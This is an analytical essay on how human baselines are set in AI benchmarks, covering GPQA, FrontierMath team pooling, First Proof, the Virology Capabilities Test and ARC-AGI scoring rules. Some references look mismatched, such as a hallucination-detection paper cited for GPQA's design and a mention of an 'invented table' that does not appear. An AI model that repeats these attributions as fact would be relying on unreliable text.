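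In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that each generation of inventors has more to learn than the last. Because nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered, and people learn at a limited rate, new inventors must study for longer, master a smaller part of the subject, or both. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge.

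In his model, D is the amount of knowledge behind a kind of invention, such as aircraft or drugs, and K is the amount that one person learns. The share that the person covers is:

Breadth = K / D

The people working on an invention must together cover all the knowledge it requires, D. If breadth is the share of D that one person covers, the smallest possible team is 1 / breadth, rounded up. Suppose the knowledge behind aircraft doubles while engineers learn only 40% more. An engineer who once covered all of it now covers 70%, so the work needs two people.

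Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin, an engineer, was probably the only person in the world who did.

To see whether the burden has grown, Jones studied 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories he examined. He also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors. Among those who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade.

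One study measured specialisation by checking whether inventors who worked alone switched fields from one patent to the next. With patents divided into 414 fields, they switched a little over half the time, and this share fell by about 6% per decade, or roughly three percentage points.

In fields with more to learn, inventors specialize more narrowly and work in bigger teams. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about age 29. Jones explains that people can choose their field, so few would enter one that demanded many more years of study for the same reward.

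Patents record what people chose to work on, which may be less than they could have done. An inventor who stays with engines might also be able to design pumps. The inventors whose ages are known were also unusual, because nearly all of them owned their patents, while most patents belong to companies. But inventors came to train for longer and switch fields less, which is hard to explain unless there was more to learn. If the amount of knowledge had stayed the same, longer study should have made them broader. Jones's data are good evidence that people have become more specialised, but they don't measure how a physicist would score on a chemistry test.

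### What carries over to another field

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) reports, from older research on experts, that radiologists are more than 90% accurate within their specialty and that chess masters find the best move almost at once. Experts can do this because they have learned to recognise the patterns that matter in their field, which saves them a lot of slow reasoning. But the patterns a radiologist has learned are of little use in a chess game.

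In a 1980s experiment, the psychologist James Voss and colleagues asked people how they would increase crop production in the Soviet Union if they were in charge of it. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other regions such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet policy. Both groups of political scientists spent a long time analysing the problem, while the chemists and undergraduates spent little. The chemists reasoned about as well as the undergraduates.

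A specialist's score outside their field therefore probably depends on how far the task is from that field. The Latin America specialists could use much of what they knew, but years of chemistry research didn't seem to help with Soviet farming. People who do well on one basic mental test tend to do well on others, but this general ability doesn't give them the knowledge that a question from another field requires.

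Specialists can also lose some of their advantage when the subject stays the same but the setting changes. *Expertise in the Field Fades in the Lab* describes experts whose predictions in their own domain were internally consistent, and more so than novices' predictions. The same experts were markedly less consistent on a laboratory exercise with the same underlying structure. They may have cared less about the exercise, or been unable to apply skills learned on the job to an abstract version of it. A benchmark question resembles the exercise more than the job, so human baselines may understate what specialists can do at work.

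For some tasks, the best person may not be a specialist. Writing about intelligence analysts in *Reducing Analytic Error*, Johnston says that experts beat novices at recognising patterns and solving problems, but that their narrowness makes their forecasts unreliable. On a forecasting benchmark, the best-per-task baseline might come from generalists.

### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues measured the gap directly with the benchmark GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) by testing scientists both inside and outside their fields. It has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026). Experts in those subjects wrote the questions so that a web search would be of little help.

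The specialists who took the test had a doctorate in the field of the question or were working towards one. They got 65% right, or 74% if we don't count clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that the outsiders had, or were pursuing, doctorates in other fields, and that they had incentives to do well. They could use the web without restriction and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, but they got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

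We can use these scores to estimate both baselines. Suppose that a test consists of equal parts physics, chemistry and biology, and that the averages of 65% and 34% hold in each. A physicist who takes the whole test can expect:

(65 + 34 + 34) / 3 ≈ 44%

Three specialists who each answer the questions from their own field would get 65%, 21 points more than the physicist. An AI that scored 55% would be well ahead of the physicist but well behind the specialists.

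The gap grows with the number of fields. If there are n equally large fields, it is:

Gap = (n − 1)/n × (score inside the field − score outside it)

For GPQA the difference in brackets is 31 points, so the gap would be about 16 points with two fields and 28 with ten, and it would always be less than 31. These figures are based on typical specialists, who score 65% in their own fields. The baselines defined earlier use the best people, who would presumably score higher.

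Because GPQA is multiple choice, the raw scores also hide part of the difference in knowledge. Suppose that people either know the answer or guess at random, and let k be the share of answers they know. Their score is then:

Score = k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, specialists know 53% of the answers in their own field and outsiders know 12%. The physicist would know about 26% of the answers on the three-part test, about half as many as the three specialists, although the physicist's raw score of 44% is two-thirds of theirs. The correction is rough because people who don't know an answer can often rule out one or two of the options.

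### Why the Diamond subset exaggerates the gap

AI developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists scores there of 81.2% for specialists and 21.9% for outsiders. The 59-point gap is almost twice as large as on the full set, and the outsiders scored lower than they would be expected to by random guessing.

Most of the increase comes from how Rein and colleagues chose the questions. They kept those that both of the specialists who checked them had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had answered wrongly, and they calculated the published human scores from those same answers. They must have allowed some exceptions, presumably for mistakes that a specialist later recognised, because the specialists would otherwise have scored 100%.

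To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that specialists and outsiders are equally good, and that everyone has a 50% chance of getting any question right. Two specialists and three outsiders answer each question, and we keep only the questions that both specialists and at most one outsider got right. On those questions, the specialists score 100% and the outsiders average 25%, a 75-point gap that is entirely due to luck and selection.

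Specialists know more than outsiders, so part of the gap on Diamond is real. Testing people who had no part in choosing the questions can help show how much. OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates, and they scored 69.7% on Diamond, more than 11 points below the original specialists and not far above the 65% that specialists scored on the full set. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but we would expect a drop if selection had raised the first score. New outsiders would probably score higher than the original 21.9%, since selection may have lowered that score and guessing gives 25%.

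A scientist who scores 69.7% in their own field and 25% in the other two would score about 40% across all three subjects. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, about level with that scientist but 30 points behind specialists who each answered questions from their own field.

By June 2026 the best models had reached 93% to 94%, according to labindex, a website that collects benchmark results. That is higher than any of the human scores, and close to the maximum if about 8% of the questions are invalid, as Epoch AI estimates.

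For a model in the middle of the range, the choice of human score could still determine whether it is reported as beating human experts. A score of 75% on Diamond is higher than that of OpenAI's experts but lower than that of the original specialists. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which describes the tests the company runs, gives the human scores for Diamond as 65% and 34%. These scores are from the full set, and comparing a model with them makes it look better than comparing it with specialists who took the same 198 questions.

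### One chemist inside and outside his specialty

GPQA divides people by broad subject, but chemists also specialise within chemistry. *ChemExplain* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose questions each show a molecule or reaction and give four options for the structural feature that best explains an observed effect. Eight chemists answered 600 of its questions. One of them, a faculty member with more than 15 years of experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, also marked which questions fell outside his main research area.

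| | Questions | The chemist | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside his area | 340 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his area | 260 | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All | 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

Much as in the invented table, the AI has the higher average and the specialist is far ahead in his own area. GPT-5.4 scored about 3 points above the eight chemists' average of 73.3% and about 3 points below the best chemist's 80.0%. If other specialists are as good in their areas as this specialist is in his, a composite of them would score about 94%, some 17 points above the model.

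The chemist's two scores differ by 52 points, more than the scores of scientists and outsiders differ on the full GPQA, even though all the questions are about chemistry. After a correction for guessing, however, the ratios are similar. The chemist knew about 92% of the answers inside his area and 23% outside it, a ratio of four to one, compared with about four and a half to one for GPQA.

But the chemist decided which questions were in his field while he was taking the test, and a question that someone can't answer easily seems to belong to another field. He missed 150 of the questions he placed outside his field. If 50 of those belonged inside it, he would have scored 82% inside and 52% outside, and the difference would shrink to 30 points. A fairer test would have another chemist sort the questions in advance.

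When one of the eight chemists didn't know an answer, some of the others evidently often did. All eight chose the right answer on only 8% of the questions, but the right answer got the most votes on 99.7%.

### Human groups on a capability scale

GPQA and *ChemExplain* each measure the gap in points on a single test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to express it in terms of AI progress. It started from a statistical method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which uses scores on many benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. The method can place models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The Policy Lab entered groups of people as if they were models, using human scores from published studies.

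| Group | Capability | Tests behind the estimate | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU, ScienceQA, TriviaQA | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH, OSWorld | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond, MMLU | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath, PRBench Finance | After GPT-5, if at all |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH, GeoBench | Forecast for October 2027 |

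The skilled generalist ranks just below Claude 3 Opus, and the domain expert is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who compared AI with generalists could therefore have announced that it had overtaken humans about a year before someone who compared it with specialists, even if both used the same models and tests.

The choice of human standard made a difference of about a year. AI developers closed a gap comparable to the 21 points between generalists and specialists on a science test in that time, which is roughly how long it takes to release a new generation of models. The disagreement has lasted longer because people keep moving to harder tests, on which the gap between generalists and specialists widens again.

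The experts in this table answered only questions from their own subjects, so the one-person baseline probably falls between the generalist and the expert. AI would have passed that baseline sometime between early 2024 and 2025.

At roughly one unit per year, AI would take about five months to go from the expert's level to the committee's, and about two years to go from the expert's level to the top performer's. The two-year estimate roughly agrees with the Policy Lab's own forecast, whose 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028. The strongest model in its data was GPT-5, at 2.81, which is 0.16 below the committee. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so AI may well have passed the committee too.

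### How little data there is

Most groups' positions on the scale are based on two to four scores. Domain experts have two scores from GPQA Diamond, the 81.2% and 69.7% discussed above, and an estimated 89.8% on MMLU. The generalists' 21.9% is also from Diamond. The way Diamond's questions were selected widened the gap between the two groups on that test, so it may also have widened the gap on the scale, and the real delay between the two crossings may have been less than a year.

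The top performer is a composite of two people. One is the best player in GeoBench, a test of working out where pictures were taken. The other is a mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. That score covers problems of all levels, but the Policy Lab uses it for the hardest level, where even a gold medallist might do worse. The generalists' score on MATH comes from one computer science student.

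The scale also works only for some kinds of task. The Policy Lab left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that are easy for people and used to be hard for AI models. When it put them back, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and generalists the difficult scientific ones, so the method gave ordinary people credit for doing well where AI did badly. Adding estimated scores for the missing combinations of group and test moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still seemed to rank too high. Fixing this properly would require giving the same people both kinds of test.

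These problems are common. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices. The researchers concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI, even though developers often use them to call their models "super-human". The Policy Lab reports the same difficulty with its own sources. Some studies tested thousands of crowd workers and others a handful of experts, with different incentives, time limits and tools.

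Differences in test conditions could easily affect scores as much as the gap between specialists and generalists does. A specialist with five minutes and no reference books may do worse than an outsider with an hour and a search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks developers to describe what resources the human participants had and how their test differed from the AI's.

The word "specialist" can be vague. *SciPredict*, which matched people to questions by subfield, lists zoology and digital technologies in education among its chemistry group's areas of expertise. Some of those people may also have been good chemists, but including them could make the baseline lower than one set by people who work on the exact topic.

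### Virologists in their own specialties

On the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, AI kept its lead even when each question went to the right specialist. Defenders of specialists often expect this kind of matching to erase an AI's lead. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety developed the test with other researchers to measure practical problem-solving in virology.

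The virologists had doctoral-level training and answered questions in their declared areas of expertise. They could also use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the results. Chow reported for TIME, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

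The experts each answered a selection of questions while the models answered all of them, so the averages would be misleading if the experts' selections happened to be harder. But the researchers also compared o3 with each virologist on just the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

A related test of knowledge about human pathogens has a similar human baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says a score of 31% is enough to exceed the median expert, again on questions chosen to suit each expert's area. It warns that this figure comes from those selections rather than the whole test, so a model's overall score is only roughly comparable.

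Specialists may have done so badly on their own subjects partly because the researchers set out to write extremely difficult questions, and some of the virologists may have tried less hard than they would at work. Another possible reason follows from Jones's burden of knowledge. The area of expertise that someone declares on a form can be much wider than what they have worked on, so a virologist may be partly a generalist even within their declared area. The chemist in *ChemExplain* sorted his questions one at a time, which defines his expertise much more narrowly and may help explain why he did so well within it.

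AI also passed these specialists early. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, above the virologists' average, and the October version scored 33.6%. On the Policy Lab's scale, models didn't reach the domain expert's level until 2025. The one-year gap between AI matching generalists and matching specialists is thus an average over a few tests, and in some fields AI matched specialists no later than generalists.

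Comparing o3 with the best virologists could have given a different result. About 6% of the virologists tested did at least as well as o3 on their own questions, and the best-per-task baseline needs only one person to do better than o3 on each question. Whether that baseline was above o3 depends on whether different virologists got different questions right, which the 22.1% average and the 94% figure don't measure.

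## What pooled human scores measure

A pooled score for the virologists would count every question that at least one of them got right. A panel can solve more tasks than any one of its members because they know different things, or simply because it gets more tries. The difference matters when comparing the panel with AI, since a model can be given more tries too.

### Eight teams on FrontierMath

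To get a human baseline for FrontierMath, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in 2025 for about forty people. Some were undergraduates with outstanding competition records, and others had or were working towards a doctorate. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the web and write code, but could not use AI or ask anyone outside the team. Epoch AI chose problems that limited the role of background knowledge. It also ran OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on FrontierMath, on the same problems.

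| | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| Best teams | 26% | 6 |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% | 8 |

The model scored slightly higher than the average team, slightly lower than the best team and clearly lower than the teams' pooled score. A reporter could have used the same answers to write that AI had overtaken mathematicians or that it still trailed them.

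Epoch AI thinks the average human score is probably too low because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). It thinks the pooled score is probably too high because the humans had eight chances at each problem and o4-mini had one. Epoch AI compares pooling to pass@8, the share of tasks an AI solves in at least one of eight attempts. It estimates human performance in the competition at about 20% to 30%, a range that includes o4-mini's score.

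Even the 19% is a team score, with four or five people working on each set of answers. Nobody measured what a single competitor would have scored alone.

### How much eight tries should help

Let pᵢ be the chance of solving problem i in one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent. For n problems, the expected score from k attempts is:

pass@k = (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, eight teams together would solve about 81% of the problems on average (1 − 0.81⁸), or about 19. They solved only 8 because the teams mostly solved the same ones.

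We can also see from the totals that the teams often solved the same problems. Eight teams averaging 19% on 23 problems must have given about 35 correct answers between them. That would have been enough to cover every problem, but the teams solved only eight, with more than four teams solving each of those on average. No team solved the other 15.

The teams' similar results don't mean they had the same skills. Problems also differ in difficulty, and eight tries don't help with a problem that nobody in the room can solve.

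### Expertise or extra tries

On the eight problems that needed no more than an undergraduate's background, Epoch AI reports that the average team solved about half, as did o4-mini, and the pool solved 75%. Pooling therefore added about two problems on which specialist knowledge was not the main obstacle. Teams may have had different ideas or avoided each other's slips, but the gain seems to come much more from having extra tries than from having extra expertise.

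The other 15 problems needed more background. Subtracting one set of results from the other suggests that the average team solved fewer than one of them and the pool solved two. All eight teams together gave only about three correct answers, so a team with the right specialist may well have succeeded where the others had no chance. The gain from pooling seems to have come in roughly equal parts from extra tries on the accessible problems and from expertise on the specialised ones. These are estimates from rounded figures, and one problem more or less would change the split. A better test would check whether the correct answers in topology, for example, came from the teams with topologists.

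A fair comparison gives humans and the AI the same number of attempts, so one team should be compared with one run of the model, and eight pooled teams with eight pooled runs. We don't know what o4-mini would have scored in eight pooled runs. If it averaged 22% per run, its pooled score (pass@8) could be anywhere from 22%, if it solved the same five problems every time, to 86%, if it had an equal chance on every problem. To overtake the human pool, it would need to solve only four problems beyond those five.

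Some evidence suggests a result towards the lower end. In preliminary tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five problems, so pooling the two models would have added nothing. At least one human team had also solved each of those five.

Pass@k also overstates how useful extra tries are in practice, because someone has to pick out the right answer. If eight mathematicians gave eight different answers and one was right, a pooled score would count that as a success, but a client wouldn't know which answer to believe. This matters little for a computer program that the client can test, but a lot for a medical diagnosis, where a wrong choice can harm the patient before anyone notices the mistake.

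### From the competition to the whole benchmark

Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath as a whole, so Epoch AI reweighted the human results to match the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. Epoch AI suggested a human baseline of 30% to 50%.

After the adjustment, o4-mini appeared to lose to the average team, which it had narrowly beaten at MIT, because it had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. But Epoch AI doubts that the adjustment is any good. The same reweighting would give o4-mini 37%, about twice its real score. The easier problems in the competition may also have been easier than their equivalents in the full benchmark, in which case the adjusted human scores are too high as well.

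More time might also have helped the teams. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while competitors who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

Models have since far exceeded all these figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports 98% on Tier 4, a later set of FrontierMath problems harder than those the MIT teams faced. No human competition has covered Tier 4, but a pool of the MIT teams would hardly score higher on it than the 35% it got on the easier problems.

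### Ten problems that people had already solved

A pooled human score can also be 100% before anyone sits the test, if every problem comes from someone who has already solved it. The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, collects problems from its contributors' own research whose solutions they have not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten such problems. Each system had 24 hours for all ten with no human help, and 30 specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

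The best AI system scored 6 out of 10 on the test. Nature headlined the result *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The headline is correct if the baseline is the best person at each task, but no mathematician took the test. The human score was 10 out of 10 because the organisers accepted only problems that people had already solved.

The organisers also screened the problems against AI. Contributors tried theirs on several models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten that made the final list. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a reference that nearly answered it. This screening is a sensible way to build a hard test for AI, but it biases a comparison with people in their favour. If someone collected ten unpublished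 theorems that AI had proved and gave them to a mathematician, AI would score 100% because only theorems it had proved were included.

### What one mathematician would score

The ten problems came from ten areas, including computability theory, stochastic equations and von Neumann algebras, and had 17 named contributors. Together the contributors have solved all ten, and each has by definition solved at least one. The best individual would therefore score at least 1 out of 10, and exactly 1 if no contributor could solve more than one problem.

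Before the test, contributors wrote statements about how hard their problems were, and these suggest the real figure might be a little higher. Sucharit Sarkar and co-authors spent perhaps four hours on theirs, most of it trying to prove a statement that turned out to be false, before they found a counterexample. A referee thought an expert who knew certain earlier papers could solve the computability problem in a few hours. Richard Schwartz expected a good graduate student in geometry who knew his earlier work to solve his problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years.

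Other problems took much longer. Larry Guth spent about two weeks on his, using a third of his working time. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy made a serious effort over four to five months. The problem in stochastic equations took three people four to five weeks, and Jonathan Mattingly wrote that it needed "the right mix of people", since some had the main idea and others knew how to prove the estimates. In several cases, then, the 100% is the score of a small team that chose its own problem and had as long as it liked, so it isn't strictly the score of the best human at each task either.

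A very good mathematician working under the AI systems' conditions, with ten unfamiliar problems and 24 hours, might solve one or two. This is a guess based on the contributors' statements, but it seems very unlikely that one person would score 6. If the guess is right, the result that *Nature* reported as a human win would be a large AI lead over any one person.

The AI systems had an advantage over such a person because of what they had read. Three of them solved Schwartz's problem by adapting the proof in his earlier paper, in places almost line by line, and mostly without crediting him. On the stochastic equations problem, however, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

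### Pooled AI scores

Pooling AI results inflates scores in the same way. In June the four systems together solved 7 of the 10 problems, just one more than the best system solved alone. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns that this total counts every problem solved by at least one system and is not a 70% score for any single system.

The results from the project's first batch, in February, are harder to interpret. The organisers posted ten problems online and gave everyone a week, and language models collectively solved at least six, according to Harvard FAS. Nobody knows how much people helped or how many attempts the models took, so their score can't be compared with that of humans given the same number of attempts. The organisers also found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check.

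Results improved in the third batch, which First Proof (2026) published in October. It tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists all five scores:

| System | Problems solved out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
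| Humanize | 0 |
| All five pooled | 10 |

The pooled human and pooled AI scores are now both 10 out of 10. The best single AI system is still one problem behind the human pool, so another headline about humans outperforming AI would be as accurate as the first, but readers would learn even less from it about any individual mathematician.

Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or more, which allows for small, easily fixed errors. A system could lose points for a wrong proof, so it had a reason not to submit one when unsure, and Siege submitted nothing for five problems. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed. For the same reason, the rise from 6 to 9 is only a rough measure of progress.

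ProofCouncil also shows how to count extra attempts fairly. The program calls several commercial models, uses them to criticise and improve the work, and submits one proof per problem. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the program's components. Unlike a pooled score, ProofCouncil's score of 9 doesn't depend on a referee finding the one good proof among many, because the program selects which proof to submit.

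In June ProofCouncil spent about $350 per problem, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12. On the 9 problems that *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares, ProofCouncil solved 6 and the single queries solved 4. In October ProofCouncil spent $1,888 on all ten problems, about fifty times the $36 spent on GPT-6 Astra, and produced two more correct proofs.

### The 100% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Its leaderboard gives a human score of 100%, which comes from how the puzzles were selected. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that they had 407 members of the public try candidate puzzles and kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved some part of it within two tries.

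The 100% is therefore an entry rule. Any set of puzzles would get the same human score after the organisers had removed those that fewer than two people solved. Chollet and colleagues also report how often people succeeded, and the answer depends on what they count:

| What the figure counts | Human success |
|---|---|
| All attempts, including at puzzles later dropped | 62% |
| Attempts at puzzles in the final benchmark | 66% |
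| The final benchmark, averaged by task | 75% |
| The 120 tasks used to score AI models | about 53% |
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% |

The 53% comes from a chart in the paper, which implies that an average of just under five of the nine or ten people who tried each of those 120 tasks solved it. The benchmark's website has given an average of 60%. The 66% and 75% are higher at least partly because they also cover a public training set, where Chollet and colleagues put the puzzles that most people found easy.

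Luck helps some very hard puzzles through the entry rule. Suppose that only one person in ten can solve a certain puzzle and that ten people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

About a quarter of such puzzles would enter the benchmark and count as solvable by humans. Most of those puzzles would then have fewer than two solvers in a new group of ten people.

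The averages may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping the difficult ones. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that someone viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. A person who looked at a puzzle briefly and skipped it could therefore lower the average as much as someone who spent ten minutes on it and got it wrong.

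By contrast, the 98% human score listed for the older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, is one person's result. Two people attempted its private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues made the puzzles harder for the second version, but a reader who compares its 100% with the first version's 98% might conclude that they had become slightly easier for people.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This is far above the average tester's score and about four points below the listed human score, which no individual is known to have reached.

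### Who wins at ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize Foundation describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans because every game was beaten by at least two people. Testers could play each game only once, and the organisers revised or dropped games that proved too difficult.

In the foundation's published results for the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten testers won the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 won the hardest. One game with few wins had 54 plays, which lowers the overall rate. If every game counts equally, the average win rate is 45%.

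These results let us calculate what a pool of any size would score. If c of the n people who tried a game won it, the chance that k of them, chosen at random, include at least one winner is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The averages over the 25 games are:

| People pooled on each game | Games with at least one winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
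| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 93% |
| Everyone who tried it | 100% |

A "human score" on these games can therefore range from 45% to 100%, depending on the size of the panel. An AI that won 80% of the games in a single run would score higher than a typical pair of people and lower than a typical group of five.

Pooling raises the score much faster here than on FrontierMath, mainly because Epoch AI kept the 15 problems that nobody solved, whereas ARC Prize Foundation dropped its impossible games. If Epoch AI had dropped those problems too, FrontierMath would also have been "100% solvable by humans". The same answers would have given the human pool 100% on the remaining eight problems, the average team about 55% and o4-mini 63%.

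### Counting moves

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out how the benchmark turns action counts into scores. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then:

Level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring penalizes extra actions much more than a simple ratio would. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for many bad levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can think as long as it likes between them without lowering its score.

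A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2 and so on. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that finishes the first four of five levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 67%, however quickly it plays them. The overall score is the average over all games.

In April 2026, the baseline h changed from the second-best player to the median player. Scores barely moved, but the best models were then below 1% overall. The change can matter much more for a strong AI. If the second-best person takes 40 actions and the median person takes 60, an AI that takes 60 would have scored 44% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one.

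### The median of those who finished

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calculates its median human baseline using only the participants who completed the level. The baseline excludes those who got stuck because they have no action count, so its median person is better at that game than the median person who played it.

This selection is strongest on the last levels, which also carry the most weight. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the typical player has no finishing time. In five games, only two or three people finished. The median of three finishers is the second-fastest, and so is the "median" of two, because the rule takes the slower of the middle two when the number of finishers is even. The new baseline on the final levels of those five games is therefore the second-best player, the same as the old baseline.

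We can also estimate an upper limit for the average tester's score. The public table lists how many levels the ten most successful players of each game completed, and the scoring rule sets a maximum score for each of those players. If we leave out the game with 54 plays, where most players are missing from the list, the average tester could have scored at most 60% to 63%, even with perfect efficiency on every completed level. Real testers wasted moves, so their true average must be lower. A score of 100% is therefore far above ordinary human performance, though below the best human performance at each level.

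To score 100%, a single AI system must complete every level of every game efficiently enough to earn full marks, whereas the human score of 100% means that at least two of about ten people won each game, however many moves they took.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The latest models' results depend heavily on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, the "Provider Adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

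| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November 2026 figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz. All four figures are for a set of private games that *ARC-AGI-3* describes as significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI. The average tester could not have scored much above 60% on the easier public games, so both models probably do better than the average tester even in the standard setup.

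At its highest reasoning effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median finisher is better than a typical player, so this is stronger evidence than beating the median player would be.

The standard setup is better for ranking models from different companies, but the adapted one is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players kept their train of thought between moves. A third setup, in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, is harder to compare with the human results, because the players had no such tools or even a scratch pad.

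Comparing scores from different setups can mislead as badly as comparing scores with different baselines. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapted setup and Sol's from the standard one. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol.

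Reported AI scores can also be the best of several tries. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup, and the headline figure for each setup is the highest of the six scores. This hardly matters in the adapted setup, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. In the standard setup they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so reporting a different run could have put the same model well below the average tester.

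## Whether an AI may have weak spots

An AI can outscore every person overall and still fail at something nearly everyone can do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Some researchers think a failure like that rules out general intelligence. Hassabis seems to agree, since he demands consistency, and two recent definitions of AGI list the abilities an AI must have. Others reply that people have weak spots too. Chen and colleagues, for example, mention that Einstein spoke no Mandarin.

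An AI has a jagged profile when it combines strengths and weaknesses that don't occur together in people. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that the weak spots are hard to predict, since a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

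### A well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out the psychometric definition mentioned earlier. Its standard is one well-educated adult, not "a superhuman aggregate" of all such adults. An AI therefore needn't match a lawyer at law and a physician at medicine.

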